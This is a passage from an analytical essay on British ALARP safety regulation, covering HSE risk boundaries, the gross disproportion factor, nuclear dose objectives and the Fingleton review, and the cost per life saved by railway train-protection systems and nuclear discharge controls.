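One objection to setting limits this way is that the people who chose the boundaries may not have represented those who bear the risks. Another is that comparisons with other dangers may not justify imposing a risk on anyone. The public may also have had too little chance to examine the figures, which can look like the result of a bargain.

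HSE's record on representation is mixed. The commission that oversaw HSE had members representing employers, employees, local authorities and the public. But a working group chaired by HSE's director general wrote the 1992 document, with help from specialists in fields such as radiation and reliability. According to Hansard (1988), only 24 organisations and individuals had commented on the first version by July 1988. HSE later applied the document's figures to people living beside chemical works, who had little reason to comment on a document about nuclear power stations.

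The moral objection is that the comparisons cannot show that imposing a risk is justified. Motorists and roofers get a quick journey or a wage for the risks they run, while a plant's neighbours may get very little from it. HSE describes the public as having the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society", but whether they should bear it for this reason is a moral question that accident statistics cannot settle. Abolishing the upper boundary would not help them, though, because cost-benefit analysis alone sets no limit on what one person may have to bear. HSE includes the boundary because it believes everyone has a right to some minimum protection.

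HSE can defend itself better on public scrutiny. It published all the comments it received in 1988, and Barnes examined the document closely at a public inquiry. HSE also wrote that the final judgement belonged to the people who bear the risks as well as to experts.

HSE conceded in 2001 that the choice of boundaries would be "the outcome of much deliberation and negotiation" and would reflect the values of those involved. This seems hard to avoid, since how much risk people should have to live with is a question of values, and negotiating in public is probably better than leaving the choice to an official. But the same negotiation could have ended at 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50,000. HSE treats the boundaries as guidelines, which is a reasonable way to use negotiated figures, but an engineer who puts one into a formula for F is treating it as a measurement.

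### What happens to F when a boundary moves

On the simplest reading of HID's schedule, F is 1 at the lower boundary and 10 at the upper one. At the example plant, the risk to each resident is 1 in 100,000 and the safety system has a disproportion ratio of 4.

| Lower boundary | Upper boundary | F for the plant | Most the operator must spend | Must the operator install the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
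| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.8, 3.2 or 5.5, depending on the curve | £182,000 to £550,000 | Depends on the curve |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | £100,000 | No |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | £1,000,000 | Yes |

Moving either boundary to 1 in 100,000 puts the plant exactly on that boundary, so the shape of the curve no longer matters. The plant, the system and the residents are the same in all three rows, but the maximum the operator must spend varies by a factor of ten.

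An upper boundary of 1 in 100,000 is plausible. Barnes proposes it, and HSE uses the same figure when it advises on new housing near chemical sites, advising against most developments where the risk is higher. HSE does this because refusing planning permission costs much less than making an existing site safer. That is sensible, but it means that if the plant's 400 neighbours had not yet moved in, their risk would be the highest that HSE would normally accept. A lower boundary of 1 in 100,000 has less support, although HSE's argument from ordinary behaviour does not rule it out.

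Goose's proposed factor does not have this weakness. Its scores use expected deaths and the size of accidents, so moving the boundaries would not change them.

The boundaries for individual risk also do not depend on how many people are at risk. Suppose that 4 million people instead of 400 each faced a 1 in 100,000 annual risk from accidents that kill one person at a time. Average deaths would rise from 0.004 a year to 40, but each person's risk would be the same, so the activity would stay in the middle band and F would not change. The analyst would count the larger population when valuing the safety measure, since halving the risk for 25 years would prevent 500 deaths, worth £1 billion. But the upper boundary is supposed to rule out an activity whatever its benefits, and it would not rule out this one, which would kill an average of 40 people a year.

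HSE's limit on societal risk also applies if a single accident would kill everyone. If that limit is extended in proportion from 50 deaths to 4 million, the maximum frequency is 1 in 400 million a year. A frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year is 4,000 times that maximum, but it is within the limit for an accident that kills 400 people.

HSE's upper limit for societal risk comes from one political decision. Parliament discussed reports on the danger from industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, and ministers judged that after improvements the risk was just tolerable. HSE based its criterion on that judgement and warns that it may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam. Extended to 100 deaths, the Canvey limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, puts the equivalent level for a nuclear site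 at 1 in 100,000. Lewis found that regulators around the world largely agree on upper limits for individual risk, but their limits for societal risk differ by a factor of more than 100.

### The radiation objective

In nuclear regulation, the lower boundary became a dose of radiation. The unit of dose is the sievert, and a millisievert (mSv) is a thousandth of one. Regulators assume that any dose, however small, adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size, an assumption known as the linear no-threshold model. The added risk of death is 5% per sievert. The dose that matches a risk of 1 in a million is therefore:

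0.000001 / 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts = 0.02 mSv

ONR used 0.02 mSv a year as its "basic safety objective" for the dose that a site in normal operation gives to anyone living outside it. Fingleton considers this far too cautious. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, 135 times as much, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. One transatlantic flight gives about 0.08 mSv.

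The comparison is striking but does not prove that the objective is wrong. At 5% per sievert, a dose of 2.7 mSv carries a risk of about 1 in 7,400, which is above HSE's intolerable boundary for the public. Judged against natural radiation, a power station could therefore impose an intolerable risk on its neighbours while only doubling their usual dose. But HSE justified 1 in a million as a small addition to the ordinary risks of life, so it has little basis for objecting to the same kind of comparison from Fingleton.

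Some of ONR's other dose levels do not follow from HSE's boundaries. For employees who work with radiation, the upper level is the legal limit of 20 mSv, which corresponds to a risk of 1 in 1,000 and matches HSE's upper boundary for workers. But ONR's objective for these employees is 1 mSv, fifty times the 0.02 mSv that corresponds to HSE's lower boundary of 1 in a million. The upper level for the public is the legal limit of 1 mSv, which corresponds to a risk of 1 in 20,000, half of HSE's 1 in 10,000. Fingleton also reports that the regulator lowered its dose objectives in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen. ONR acknowledges that its risk estimates had not changed significantly.

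### A target or a stopping point

Fingleton claims that companies and inspectors have come to treat the objectives as targets. Defenders of the system reply that an objective is not binding and only marks the point at which inspectors should stop asking for more. Fingleton answers that the name suggests a target and that ONR's own principles describe the objectives as reflecting "modern standards and expectations".

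The defenders are right about the objective's legal status, but a developer has good reason to aim for the level at which inspectors stop asking questions. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, part of the safety report for its EPR reactor, reports that the company adopted design objectives for the risk to workers and the public that matched the regulator's. It cites official guidance that meeting them could be an important part of an ALARP case. This is evidence that an objective can work as a target, but not that meeting it cost too much.

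Another of Fingleton's examples does suggest excessive spending. The designers of the Japanese reactor whose fuel pool caused a dispute also added expensive air filters, which reduced emissions by the equivalent of a ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. For a member of the public, that is 0.0001 mSv, which lowers the risk of death by 1 in 200 million a year. Even if a million people each benefited that much, the filters would prevent 0.005 deaths a year, a benefit worth £10,000. But the 0.02 mSv objective probably wasn't the reason for the filters, because the reduction is only 0.5% of the objective. The filters could have been needed to meet it only if the design would otherwise have exceeded it by a tiny margin.

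Fingleton wanted the government to define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector and to direct regulators to treat risks at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP, unless there were strong reasons not to. That would bring back something close to the 1992 meaning of the lower boundary.

### The expert panel and the new principles

In March 2026 the UK government agreed that the objective was too cautious and promised an independent expert panel to define the terms for the nuclear sector by June. It ruled out changes to the linear no-threshold model, the legal dose limits and the tolerability framework itself. If the figure of 1 in a million counts as part of that framework, the dose still works out to 0.02 mSv, and the panel can change only how regulators use it.

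The government also complained that the objective leads to safety upgrades with "no health benefits". Under the model it has chosen to keep, every dose reduction has some benefit, although it may be far too small to justify the cost.

The panel did not appear to have published a report by early December 2026. A separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Implementation Panel, has started work, but it oversees the whole reform programme, according to ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel*.

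ONR published its draft of the revised principles in July. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gave 18 September as the deadline for comments and December as the expected date for the final version. The draft replaces "basic safety objectives" with "regulatory focus levels", which ONR says "should not be viewed as targets or objectives". Inspectors are not to seek further improvements below these levels if the risk estimate is credible, although the legal duty still applies there.

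The draft also raises the level for people outside a site from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year, and the level for employees who do not work with radiation from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv. According to Fingleton, Canadian and Japanese operators typically use a range of 0.1 to 0.3 mSv when they plan public doses, so the new figure for the public is at the bottom of that range.

At 5% per sievert, a dose of 0.1 mSv carries a risk of 5 in a million. Yet the draft still puts the broadly acceptable boundary at 1 in a million and says the regulatory focus level marks that boundary. For accidents, the level for individual risk remains 1 in a million. Inspectors would therefore stop pressing for improvements at a risk of 5 in a million from routine emissions, but at 1 in a million from accidents. ONR could defend the difference by arguing that the model overestimates the harm from very low doses, but the government has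 told the panel to leave the model alone.

The new level could also change which safety measures a company must take. Fingleton reports that the nuclear industry has in practice used an F of 1 at the objective and 10 at the upper level. Suppose a site gives its most exposed neighbours 0.2 mSv a year, which carries the same 1 in 100,000 risk as the example plant. On a logarithmic scale between 0.02 and 1 mSv, F is 6.3, so the company must take a measure with a ratio of 4. If the industry applies the same practice to the new level of 0.1 mSv, F falls to 3.7 and the company may refuse the measure.

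## Judging measures singly or as a package

Whatever value F takes, an operator has to decide what to apply it to. HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis state the test for "a proposed control measure", but neither they nor the 1974 Act defines what counts as one measure. The judges in *Edwards* spoke of "measures" in the plural, but in the passages HSE relies on, they did not explain whether to weigh measures together or one at a time.

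A gas alarm could count as one measure, as two (the detector and the siren) or as part of a programme of upgrades. This choice can change what the operator must do, even when everyone agrees on F and on every cost and probability.

### A cheap measure can carry an expensive one

Without further measures, accidents at the example plant would kill an average of 0.1 residents over 25 years. Suppose half of this risk comes from leaking tanks and half from accidents when lorries unload. Measure A is the £400,000 safety system, which would prevent the leaks. Measure B is a £50,000 device that would prevent the unloading accidents. F is 3 and the VPF is £2 million.

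| What the operator assesses | Cost | Deaths prevented | Value of preventing them | Ratio | Must the operator install it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | £400,000 | 0.05 | £100,000 | 4 | No |
| B alone | £50,000 | 0.05 | £100,000 | 0.5 | Yes |
| A and B together | £450,000 | 0.1 | £200,000 | 2.25 | Yes |

The package passes because B reduces risk so much for its cost, even though combining the two measures makes A no cheaper or more effective. An inspector who wanted A could therefore present A and B as a single upgrade.

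An operator could also combine measures to avoid installing them. If A cost £600,000, the package would have a ratio of 3.25, and an operator who treated it as one project could refuse all of it, including B. HSE guards against this by counting only the costs necessary for a measure, and installing B does not require A. Its guidance contains no equivalent rule against inspectors who add a cheap measure to an expensive one.

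### The order of assessment

Now suppose the operator is considering two different measures, C at £250,000 and D at £120,000. Each would halve whatever risk remains when the operator installs it. Whichever it installs second therefore prevents only half as many deaths as it would have on its own.

| Order | First ratio | Second ratio | What the operator must install | Expected deaths remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
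| C, then D | C: £250,000 / £100,000 = 2.5 | D: £120,000 / £50,000 = 2.4 | Both | 0.025 |
| D, then C | D: £120,000 / £100,000 = 1.2 | C: £250,000 / £50,000 = 5 | D only | 0.05 |

Analysts at two identical plants could consider the same two measures in different orders and, as a result, leave one plant's neighbours with twice the risk of the other's. This is inconsistent, because the order is not a relevant difference between the plants.

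The order of measures also matters in practice. ONR points out that a company can sometimes install a simple, quick option for an early benefit and a more complete one later. This is sensible, but the quick option reduces the benefit of the later one, so a company that installs D this year may have grounds to refuse C next year.

### Options, combinations and parts

HSE's rule for choosing between options also applies to combinations of measures. The operator must implement the option or combination that leaves the lowest risk, unless its costs are grossly disproportionate. Compared with the present situation, the ratio of costs to benefits is 2.5 for C and 1.2 for D. Together they cost £370,000 for £150,000 of benefits, a ratio of about 2.5. The operator must install both, whichever the analyst considers first.

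The common baseline removes the effect of order only if the operator starts with neither measure. If D is already in place, the present situation includes it and C has a ratio of 5. A new plant has no present situation, so HSE starts from an option known to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice. If that option includes D, the designer can leave out C. The new plant could then have a higher remaining risk than an old plant that began with neither measure, although HSE expects that if the two risks differ, the new plant's will be lower.

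HSE's rule also seems to require A, because A and B together leave the lowest risk and have a ratio of only 2.25. The operator could object that the £400,000 for A is grossly disproportionate because it would prevent only 0.05 deaths. HSE's guidance does not specify whether the proviso refers to the cost of the whole combination or the cost of each part.

When a company could install a measure in several places, HSE wants it to assess the whole system. If installing the measure everywhere would cost too much, HSE says the company should check whether it is reasonably practicable in some locations, such as those with a particularly high risk. Suppose a company could fit fire barriers at ten depots for £100,000 each. A barrier would prevent 0.03 deaths at each of the two busiest depots and 0.005 at each of the other eight. The ratio of cost to benefit for all ten is 5, so the company may refuse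 to fit them all, but the ratio for the busiest two is 1.7, so it must fit barriers there.

If the two busiest depots were more dangerous, and a barrier would prevent 0.08 deaths at each, the ratio for all ten depots would fall to 2.5. If the barriers were judged as a package, the company would then have to fit all of them, even though the ratio at each quiet depot is still 10. It would have to spend £800,000 at eight depots where nothing had changed because the other two were more dangerous. The Coal Board's argument in *Edwards* about supporting every roadway raised the same problem.

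HSE therefore tells companies to break up a package that fails but not one that passes. This favours safety, as HSE believes the test should. But how much it favours safety depends on which cost-effective measures are available, not on how much danger people face.

### The economist's remedy

Economists deal with these problems through incremental analysis, which judges each step by what it adds. The analyst lists every combination of measures, including doing nothing, and discards any that costs more than another without preventing more deaths. The analyst then orders the rest from fewest deaths prevented to most and, for each step from one combination to the next, divides the extra cost by the value of preventing the extra deaths. The operator must take each step in turn, stopping before the first with a ratio above F.

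With C and D, the analyst rules out installing C alone, because D prevents as many deaths for less money. Moving from nothing to D has a ratio of 1.2, and moving from D to both has a ratio of 5, so the operator must install D but need not add C. With A and B, moving from nothing to B has a ratio of 0.5, and moving from B to both has a ratio of 4, so the operator must install B but need not add A. The order of assessment no longer matters, and B's low price no longer helps to justify A.

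Measures that fail singly can still pass as a package. HSE recognises that work may be reasonably practicable during a planned shutdown even if it would not justify a separate one. Suppose two repairs cost £50,000 each, both need the plant to close at a cost of £150,000, and each would prevent 0.03 deaths. Either repair alone has a ratio of 3.3 and fails. Done in the same shutdown, the two together have a ratio of 2.1 and pass. An analyst who stopped after finding that the first repair failed the test would miss this. When one step has a higher ratio than the next, the analyst has to drop the combination between them and calculate a single ratio for both steps.

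The whole procedure amounts to choosing the combination with the highest value of:

F × VPF × (deaths prevented) − cost

For D, this is £300,000 − £120,000 = £180,000. For C and D together, it is £450,000 − £370,000 = £80,000. Once the list of options, their effects and F are fixed, the formula gives one answer unless two combinations tie.

Somebody still has to list the options. HSE's withdrawn guidance on chemical sites required the operator to set out what more could be done and then explain why it had not been done. Suppose the manufacturer of A also sells a basic version that costs £100,000 and prevents 0.04 deaths. If the operator lists only the full system, that system fails with a ratio of 4. If the operator lists both, the basic version passes with a ratio of 1.25, and the upgrade to the full system fails with a ratio of 15. ONR expects companies to document partial options and combinations,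 which makes it harder to hide the basic version. But ten separate measures produce 1,024 combinations, so a company with a long list has to leave some out.

A factor that rises with risk creates another difficulty, because D reduces the risk before the analyst assesses C. On the logarithmic scale, F is 5.5 for the plant as it stands, so C would be required. Once D has halved the risk, F falls to 4.1 and C would no longer be required.

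It is also unclear whether the law permits incremental analysis. HSE says the duty prevents it from accepting "a less protected but significantly cheaper option", which is a fair description of installing D without C. But ONR asks two basic questions, what more the company could do and why it should not do it, and both concern the next step. ONR also wants companies to begin with the safest option. A company that began with C and D would save £250,000 and lose £50,000 of benefits by dropping C, so it would end up with D alone. An inspector who checked only whether the safest package passed, however, would require both.

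Incremental analysis shows how much safety the last pound buys, which an average over the package can hide. But with the same F, it never requires more safety than a rule that selects the safest package with an acceptable overall ratio, and in both examples it requires less.

### Measures that interact

These calculations assume that the analyst knows how the measures will work together. Langdalen, Abrahamsen and Selvik (2020), in *On the importance of systems thinking when using the ALARP principle*, argue that the tools for checking gross disproportion mostly treat measures in isolation. They think this can lead companies to spend too much and still get less safety than they intended. An analyst who looks at one measure alone may overlook some of its costs and benefits and give the wrong weight to uncertainty.

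Langdalen's doctoral thesis, *Contributions to risk management* (2020), describes "offset effects", in which other parts of a system cancel some of a new measure's benefit. For example, staff might check a tank less often once it has an alarm. Measures can also share a weakness. If C and D relied on the same power supply and always failed together, installing both would prevent no more deaths than installing one. The package would then have a ratio of 3.7 and fail the test.

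One measure can also make another more valuable. A gas detector that triggers a shut-off valve is useless without the valve, and the valve may be useless without the detector. An analyst who judged them separately would reject both, even if the pair were cheap and effective.

Langdalen's account of current practice is based on observations from industry and the literature, not on a count of decisions, so it does not show how often companies make these mistakes. HSE already wants duty holders to consider the "full picture" instead of looking at hazards in isolation, but a company could consider hazards together and still assess its safety measures one by one. Incremental analysis does not solve the problem by itself, because the analyst has to estimate the effect of each combination of measures directly, and good data may not exist for combinations that nobody has installed yet.

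### Measures that cause harm

A safety measure can also endanger people. In *Looking beyond ALARP*, the chemical engineer Kletz (2004) recalls an American proposal to cut the permitted concentration of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Opponents alleged that building the necessary equipment would kill more people than the cleaner air would save. Kletz gives no figures for the deaths caused or prevented.

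A rough calculation suggests that such cases are rare where companies apply the ALARP test. Suppose construction workers die at the 1999/2000 rate of 1 in 21,000 a year, each costs £50,000 a year to employ, and the whole cost of a measure goes on labour. One worker then dies for about every £1 billion spent. Installing the £400,000 system would cause 0.0004 deaths and prevent 0.05. Construction deaths would outweigh the benefit only if a measure cost more than about £1 billion per life saved, and even with an F of 10 the operator could refuse any measure costing more than £20 million per life saved. The danger is greater where a fixed limit or an accepted good practice requires a measure and nobody compares its costs with its benefits. Fingleton reports that in the dispute over the Japanese reactor's fuel pool, some of the alternatives to the original design would have increased risk.

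The risks of operating a safety measure day to day can matter more than the risks of building it. The chemical company ICI used to send a diluted chemical 200 miles by road. Sending it in concentrated form would have cut the cost by 80%, but the concentrate was corrosive and could have injured people in a crash. Some of Kletz's colleagues thought ICI should keep paying to send the diluted form. Kletz calculated that switching to the concentrate would prevent one death every twelve years in ordinary road accidents, and ICI switched. Kletz concedes that, strictly speaking, the company then failed to do everything reasonably practicable to prevent injuries from a spill. Kletz also describes calculations that supported a safety measure, showing that helicopter inspections of pipelines prevented more harm than the flights caused.

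HSE's guidance covers part of this problem. If a measure moves a risk from one group to another and the hazard stays the same, as when a fan blows fumes out of a workshop and towards the public, the analyst subtracts the new risk from the benefit. If the new risk comes from a different hazard, the company treats it separately and reduces it as far as reasonably practicable. HSE's example is a scaffold platform that protects passers-by from falling objects but puts the scaffolders who build it at risk of falling. The company should not introduce the measure if the risk it creates, once properly controlled, is greater than the risk it prevents.

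Whether two risks come from the same hazard can decide whether a company must introduce a measure. Suppose a £250,000 measure would prevent 0.05 deaths among the public and cause 0.04 among workers. If both risks come from the same hazard, the net benefit is 0.01 deaths prevented, the ratio of cost to benefit is 12.5 and the company may refuse. If they come from different hazards, the ratio is 2.5 and the company must go ahead. If the measure would cause 0.06 deaths among workers instead, the company must not introduce it. Subtracting the harm in every case would avoid this jump from required to forbidden. HSE comes close to doing so for old plants, where it says companies must weigh the risks of installing a measure against its later benefits.

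Kletz would keep ALARP but add a check on whether a change increases or reduces safety overall. It is hard to decide whose safety to include. After an explosion killed 28 people at Flixborough in 1974, the owners rebuilt the plant with a less hazardous process. But the new process needed phenol, which another site usually had to make by a method that Kletz considers at least as dangerous as Flixborough's old process. The change made people near Flixborough safer but moved the hazard elsewhere.

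### Risk across a portfolio

Each duty holder has to reduce only the risks it controls, so whether a measure is required can depend on who owns the sites it affects. Suppose a measure at one nuclear site would cost its owner £200,000 and prevent 0.05 deaths, but would force the site next door to spend £300,000 on controlling a resulting risk. ONR does not let the first owner count its neighbour's expense, so the ratio of cost to benefit is 2 and the owner must act. If one company owned both sites, it could make a combined case with a ratio of 5 and refuse, even though the people at risk, the danger and the total cost would be the same.

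Fingleton complains that nobody has a duty to balance risks across the nuclear sector as a whole, particularly in defence and decommissioning. For example, a delay to safety improvements at a dockyard could affect the safety of submarines at sea. Fingleton wants the Ministry of Defence to be the "controlling mind" for submarines and warheads, and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority to be the one for old civil sites. Recommendation 9 would give them until December 2027 to set up systems that share out risk from the top down. The UK government has accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations, though it intends to meet some of them by other means.

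The complaint is slightly overstated, because ONR can consider risks at other companies' sites when it decides whether to enforce the law or permit an activity. ONR calls these "strategic factors" and keeps them out of the ALARP comparison. It does not believe it has the authority to consider wider matters such as "keeping the lights on". A similar question came up in about 1984, when a fault threatened to close the reprocessing plant at Sellafield and force power stations to burn more coal. Kletz, who sat on an official committee, asked whether anyone had counted the extra risk to miners, and the chairman replied that this would be going too far.

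A controlling mind could compare such risks, but it would also have to decide when one group should bear more risk so that another bears less. The limits on individual risk would still protect each person from the most extreme trade-offs. A harder problem is that Fingleton would leave each company's own legal duty in place. Suppose an upgrade would prevent 0.02 deaths among dockyard workers but delay submarine repairs and cause 0.03 deaths at sea. If the upgrade passed the dockyard's test, the dockyard would still have to install it, unless the portfolio manager could find a lawful way to take the deaths at sea into account.

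## Different costs per life saved across industries

A body with overall control of submarines or old nuclear sites would want to know where a given sum prevents the most deaths. Critics of ALARP raise the same question about whole industries. If one industry spends £1 million to prevent a death and another spends £10 million under the same Act, the law seems to treat similar risks differently.

The best-documented British figures come from the railways. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) sets out the costs and benefits of the main systems for stopping trains that pass red signals, and *Evaluating train protection systems* (Riddington, Beck and Cowie, 2004) gives the cost of a later proposal. The main source for nuclear sites is *Regulation, proportionality and discharges of radioactive waste*, a pre-2011 presentation by Morley, Butler and McGlynn, who worked in the industry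 or advised it.

| Industry | Measure or limit | Cost per life saved | Price base | Multiple of the standard VPF at the time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | Limit in ordinary appraisal | £1.59 million | 2009 | 1 | Evans |
| Railways | Automatic train protection (rejected) | £14 million | 1994 | 18 | Calculated from Evans |
| Railways | Train Protection and Warning System (installed) | £11 million | 2002 | 9 | Calculated from Evans |
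| Railways | Faster introduction of a European system (rejected) | £75 million | About 2002 | About 60 | Riddington and colleagues |
| Chemical sites | Range allowed by official guidance | £1.8 million to £18 million | 2016 | 1 to 10 | SEPA |
| Offshore oil | Range implied by a proposed F of 2 to 10 | £4 million to £20 million | Round VPF of £2 million | 2 to 10 | Kotre |
| Nuclear | Reducing radiation doses during clean-up | Over £10 million | Before 2011 | About 10 | Morley and colleagues |

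The two figures calculated from Evans are net costs per death prevented. The net cost is the system's cost minus the cost of the damage and disruption it would prevent, and injuries count as fractions of a death. Dividing each figure by the value of preventing a fatality (VPF) at the time removes most of the effect of inflation.

Only the railway rows describe decisions about particular systems. The rows for roads, chemical sites and offshore oil give limits on spending, and a company with a limit of £18 million may never spend that much. Roads are a baseline rather than a similar case, because highway authorities rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis more consistently than other industries do.

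### Automatic train protection

Automatic train protection (ATP) continuously monitors a train's speed and applies the brakes if the driver goes too fast for the track or the signals. In 1989 a public inquiry into a crash at Clapham Junction in London recommended that British Rail introduce ATP on much of its network within five years. British Rail ran two pilot projects, which had shown by 1994 that the technology worked but was poor value for money.

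Evans estimated that automatic train protection (ATP) would cost £482 million over 20 years. It would prevent £32 million of damage and disruption, leaving a net cost of £450 million. It would also prevent casualties valued at £25 million, equivalent to about 32 deaths at the value of preventing a fatality (VPF) used at the time. The net cost was therefore about £14 million per death prevented.

These figures use a discount rate of 8%, which gives little weight to deaths prevented in later years. British Rail estimated the net cash cost at £759 million (Hansard, 1996). If the benefits were spread evenly over the 20 years, ATP would prevent about 65 deaths without discounting, at about £12 million each. The magazine StrategicRISK gave a similar figure, £11 million, as the price the government had refused to pay.

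In March 1995 the transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, accepted advice that the costs of fitting ATP across the network far outweighed the benefits. The accidents it would prevent caused about 3% of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides. According to Hansard (1995), the commission that oversaw HSE also thought other safety investments would save more lives for the money. However, ATP stayed on the two pilot lines, and the commission recommended it for new high-speed lines. Railtrack, which ran the tracks, was to look for other places where ATP might be worth the cost. Engineers were also working on a cheaper device that would brake a train approaching a red signal too fast.

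Two crashes followed on the main line west of London. Seven people died at Southall in 1997 and 31 at Ladbroke Grove in 1999, in both cases after a train passed a red signal (Dyer, *The future for UK train protection systems*). After Ladbroke Grove, Evans told BBC News (1999) that a life is "priceless" once a tragedy has happened, but that planners use a value for it when judging in advance whether a safety system is cost-effective.

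The crashes are evidence about the risk, though they do not prove that the decision was wrong. Evans's figures imply that ATP would have prevented the equivalent of about 15 deaths in the four and a half years after the decision, and the two crashes killed 38 people. If the true benefits were twice the estimate, the cost per life would fall to about £6.6 million and the disproportion ratio would fall from 18 to about 8. ATP would then be required if F were 10, but not if F were 5.

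The cost estimate was also wrong, in the other direction. By November 2000, the industry expected ATP to cost about £2 billion (Hansard, 2000). At that price, ATP would cost about £14 million per life saved even if its benefits were twice the original estimate.

Refusing ATP for the whole network could still have been a mistake for its busiest parts. Riddington and colleagues examined the line from Paddington to Didcot, where both crashes happened. They simulated 25 years of accidents 1,000 times, drawing the severity of each accident from past records. In the case they thought most likely, with a VPF of £2.5 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits of ATP exceeded its costs in 48% of the runs. The median result was a loss of £0.6 million, but the mean was a gain of £10.8 million, because a few runs contained a disaster that ATP would have prevented.

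Cost-benefit analysis normally uses the average, which favoured ATP. Riddington and colleagues suggest that a traditional analysis would have led to a recommendation against ATP, but that would be true of an analysis based on the median. The disagreement with British Rail came mostly from the inputs. British Rail had found no ready way to quantify a disaster much larger than any on record, so it left such disasters out. Raising the VPF from £2.5 million to £3.3 million, with everything else unchanged, increased the share of runs in which ATP paid for itself to 61%.

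### What the railways installed instead

The cheaper device became the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). It does not supervise a train continuously, but the industry expected it to remove over 80% of the risk that ATP would have removed. The Railway Safety Regulations 1999 required railways to fit ATP where reasonably practicable and TPWS everywhere else by the end of 2003 (Hansard, 2002).

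The government laid these regulations before Parliament in August 1999, two months before the Ladbroke Grove crash, so the crash cannot have prompted them. The crash did bring more scrutiny of the plan. The government ordered a review the next day, and Railway Gazette reported that the review's main recommendation was to fit TPWS at 12,000 critical signals and speed restrictions, as Railtrack already planned.

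TPWS cost far more than the government expected. The August 1999 estimate was £130 million to £155 million. The industry's estimate had risen to about £330 million by late 2000, and Evans later used £550 million. According to Hansard (2002), HSE valued each death prevented at £2.65 million (1997–98 prices) in its original assessment. This was more than twice the road figure of £1.14 million (2000 prices) that HSE later adopted for railways.

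Evans estimated that TPWS would prevent the equivalent of about 47 deaths and £40 million of damage. Applying those benefits to each cost estimate, and ignoring inflation between 1997 and 2002, gives these results:

| Cost estimate | Cost per life saved | Ratio at HSE's VPF of £2.65 million | Ratio at the 2002 road VPF of £1.25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| £130 million to £155 million (1999) | £1.9 million to £2.4 million | 0.7 to 0.9 | 1.5 to 1.9 |
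| £330 million (2000) | £6.1 million | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| £550 million (Evans) | £10.8 million | 4.1 | 8.6 |

TPWS would have passed an ordinary cost-benefit test on the figures available in August 1999. The final figure of £11 million corresponds to an F of about 9, which resulted from an increase in the cost and a later cut in the VPF rather than from a decision by the railways to apply that factor.

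TPWS has worked well. Evans found no fatal accidents of the kind ATP would prevent between the installation of TPWS and early 2012. A later article in the magazine RAIL also reported no fatal accident after a train passed a red signal, and put the remaining risk at 0.55 deaths a year. Eliminating that risk for 20 years would prevent 11 deaths, worth £22 million at a VPF of £2 million. Even with an F of 10, the railways would have to spend at most £220 million, about a ninth of what the industry thought ATP would cost in 2000.

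After the crashes, a joint inquiry recommended a timetable for fitting a more advanced European system on the main lines. A cross-industry report in 2002 found that keeping to this timetable would cost £75 million per life saved, the figure in the first table, because TPWS would already prevent most of the accidents. The report also argued that more people would die because passengers would switch to the roads, but Evans and a colleague later found that this effect would be small for a similar system. The government accepted the report's advice not to follow the timetable. *Train Protection*, an economic review published by HSE, agreed with that advice but found many weaknesses in the report's economic analysis.

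The railways therefore installed a system whose cost per fatality prevented was 9 times the VPF and rejected others at 18 and about 60 times. An F of 10 would produce all three decisions, so the railway record alone is not evidence of inconsistency. This holds even if discounting is left out, as Evans did for TPWS, because the ratio for ATP falls only to about 15.

### Filters and discharges at nuclear sites

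The nuclear figures are harder to defend. The Japanese-designed reactor whose air filters Fingleton criticised was the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, writes on a blog that British filter requirements forced the designers to rework most of the ventilation system, including the ducts. The change would reduce the yearly dose to the most exposed person from 2.2 to 2.1 microsieverts (thousandths of a millisievert), the same reduction Fingleton reports.

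Neither gives a cost. If the filters and the redesign cost £10 million, the reactor ran for 60 years and a million people each received the full reduction, the filters would prevent 0.3 deaths, at £33 million per life saved. If only 1,000 people lived close enough to receive the full reduction, and the benefit to everyone else were negligible, the cost would be £33 billion per life saved.

But these calculations leave out accidents. The filters catch particles, but *Assessing new nuclear power station designs* (Environment Agency and Natural Resources Wales, 2017) lists the reactor's main discharges to the air in normal operation as noble gases, carbon-14 and tritium. After an accident, the air could carry far more radioactive particles, and the filters would be much more useful. A fair cost per life would have to include the deaths they might prevent in an accident.

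The two critics also disagree about why the designers added the filters. Devanney believes the regulator did not dispute the dose calculation but insisted on the filters anyway. Fingleton cites the case as an example of companies adding controls because they expect that to be easier than arguing. On either account, nobody seems to have set a value of F and applied it.

Devanney partly defends the regulator, noting that other reactor designers had already met the requirement and could have complained of favouritism if the regulator had excused this one. Treating reactors alike can therefore widen the difference in cost per life saved between nuclear power and other industries. No British operator paid to install the filters, because the planned reactors at Wylfa in Wales were never built.

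Morley and colleagues report much larger spending plans at Sellafield, where several plants to treat liquid waste before discharge would have a capital cost of up to £500 million. They estimate that a year's discharges from the entire British nuclear industry would eventually cause 0.4 deaths. Even if the new plants eliminated all those discharges for 25 years, they would prevent only 10 deaths, at £50 million each. The presentation's figure of "over £10 million" may therefore be too low for these plants, but the presentation does not show how that figure was calculated.

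HSE's view that F should rise with risk cannot explain this spending. Nobody outside the sites faced a yearly risk above 1 in 100,000 from the discharges, and most of the collective dose went to people whose risk was below 1 in 10 billion. At risks this low, F should have been close to its minimum, so companies applying HSE's scale would have spent less per life saved here than on the railways.

This is probably because a different test applied. Environmental law required companies to control discharges by the "best practicable means", and Morley and colleagues complain that this test included no way to ensure value for money. They describe a London hospital that spent £500,000 on tanks for holding radioactive iodine. The hospital bypassed the tanks, which would have reduced a sewage worker's yearly dose by 180 microsieverts but given hospital workers 1,500 microsieverts.

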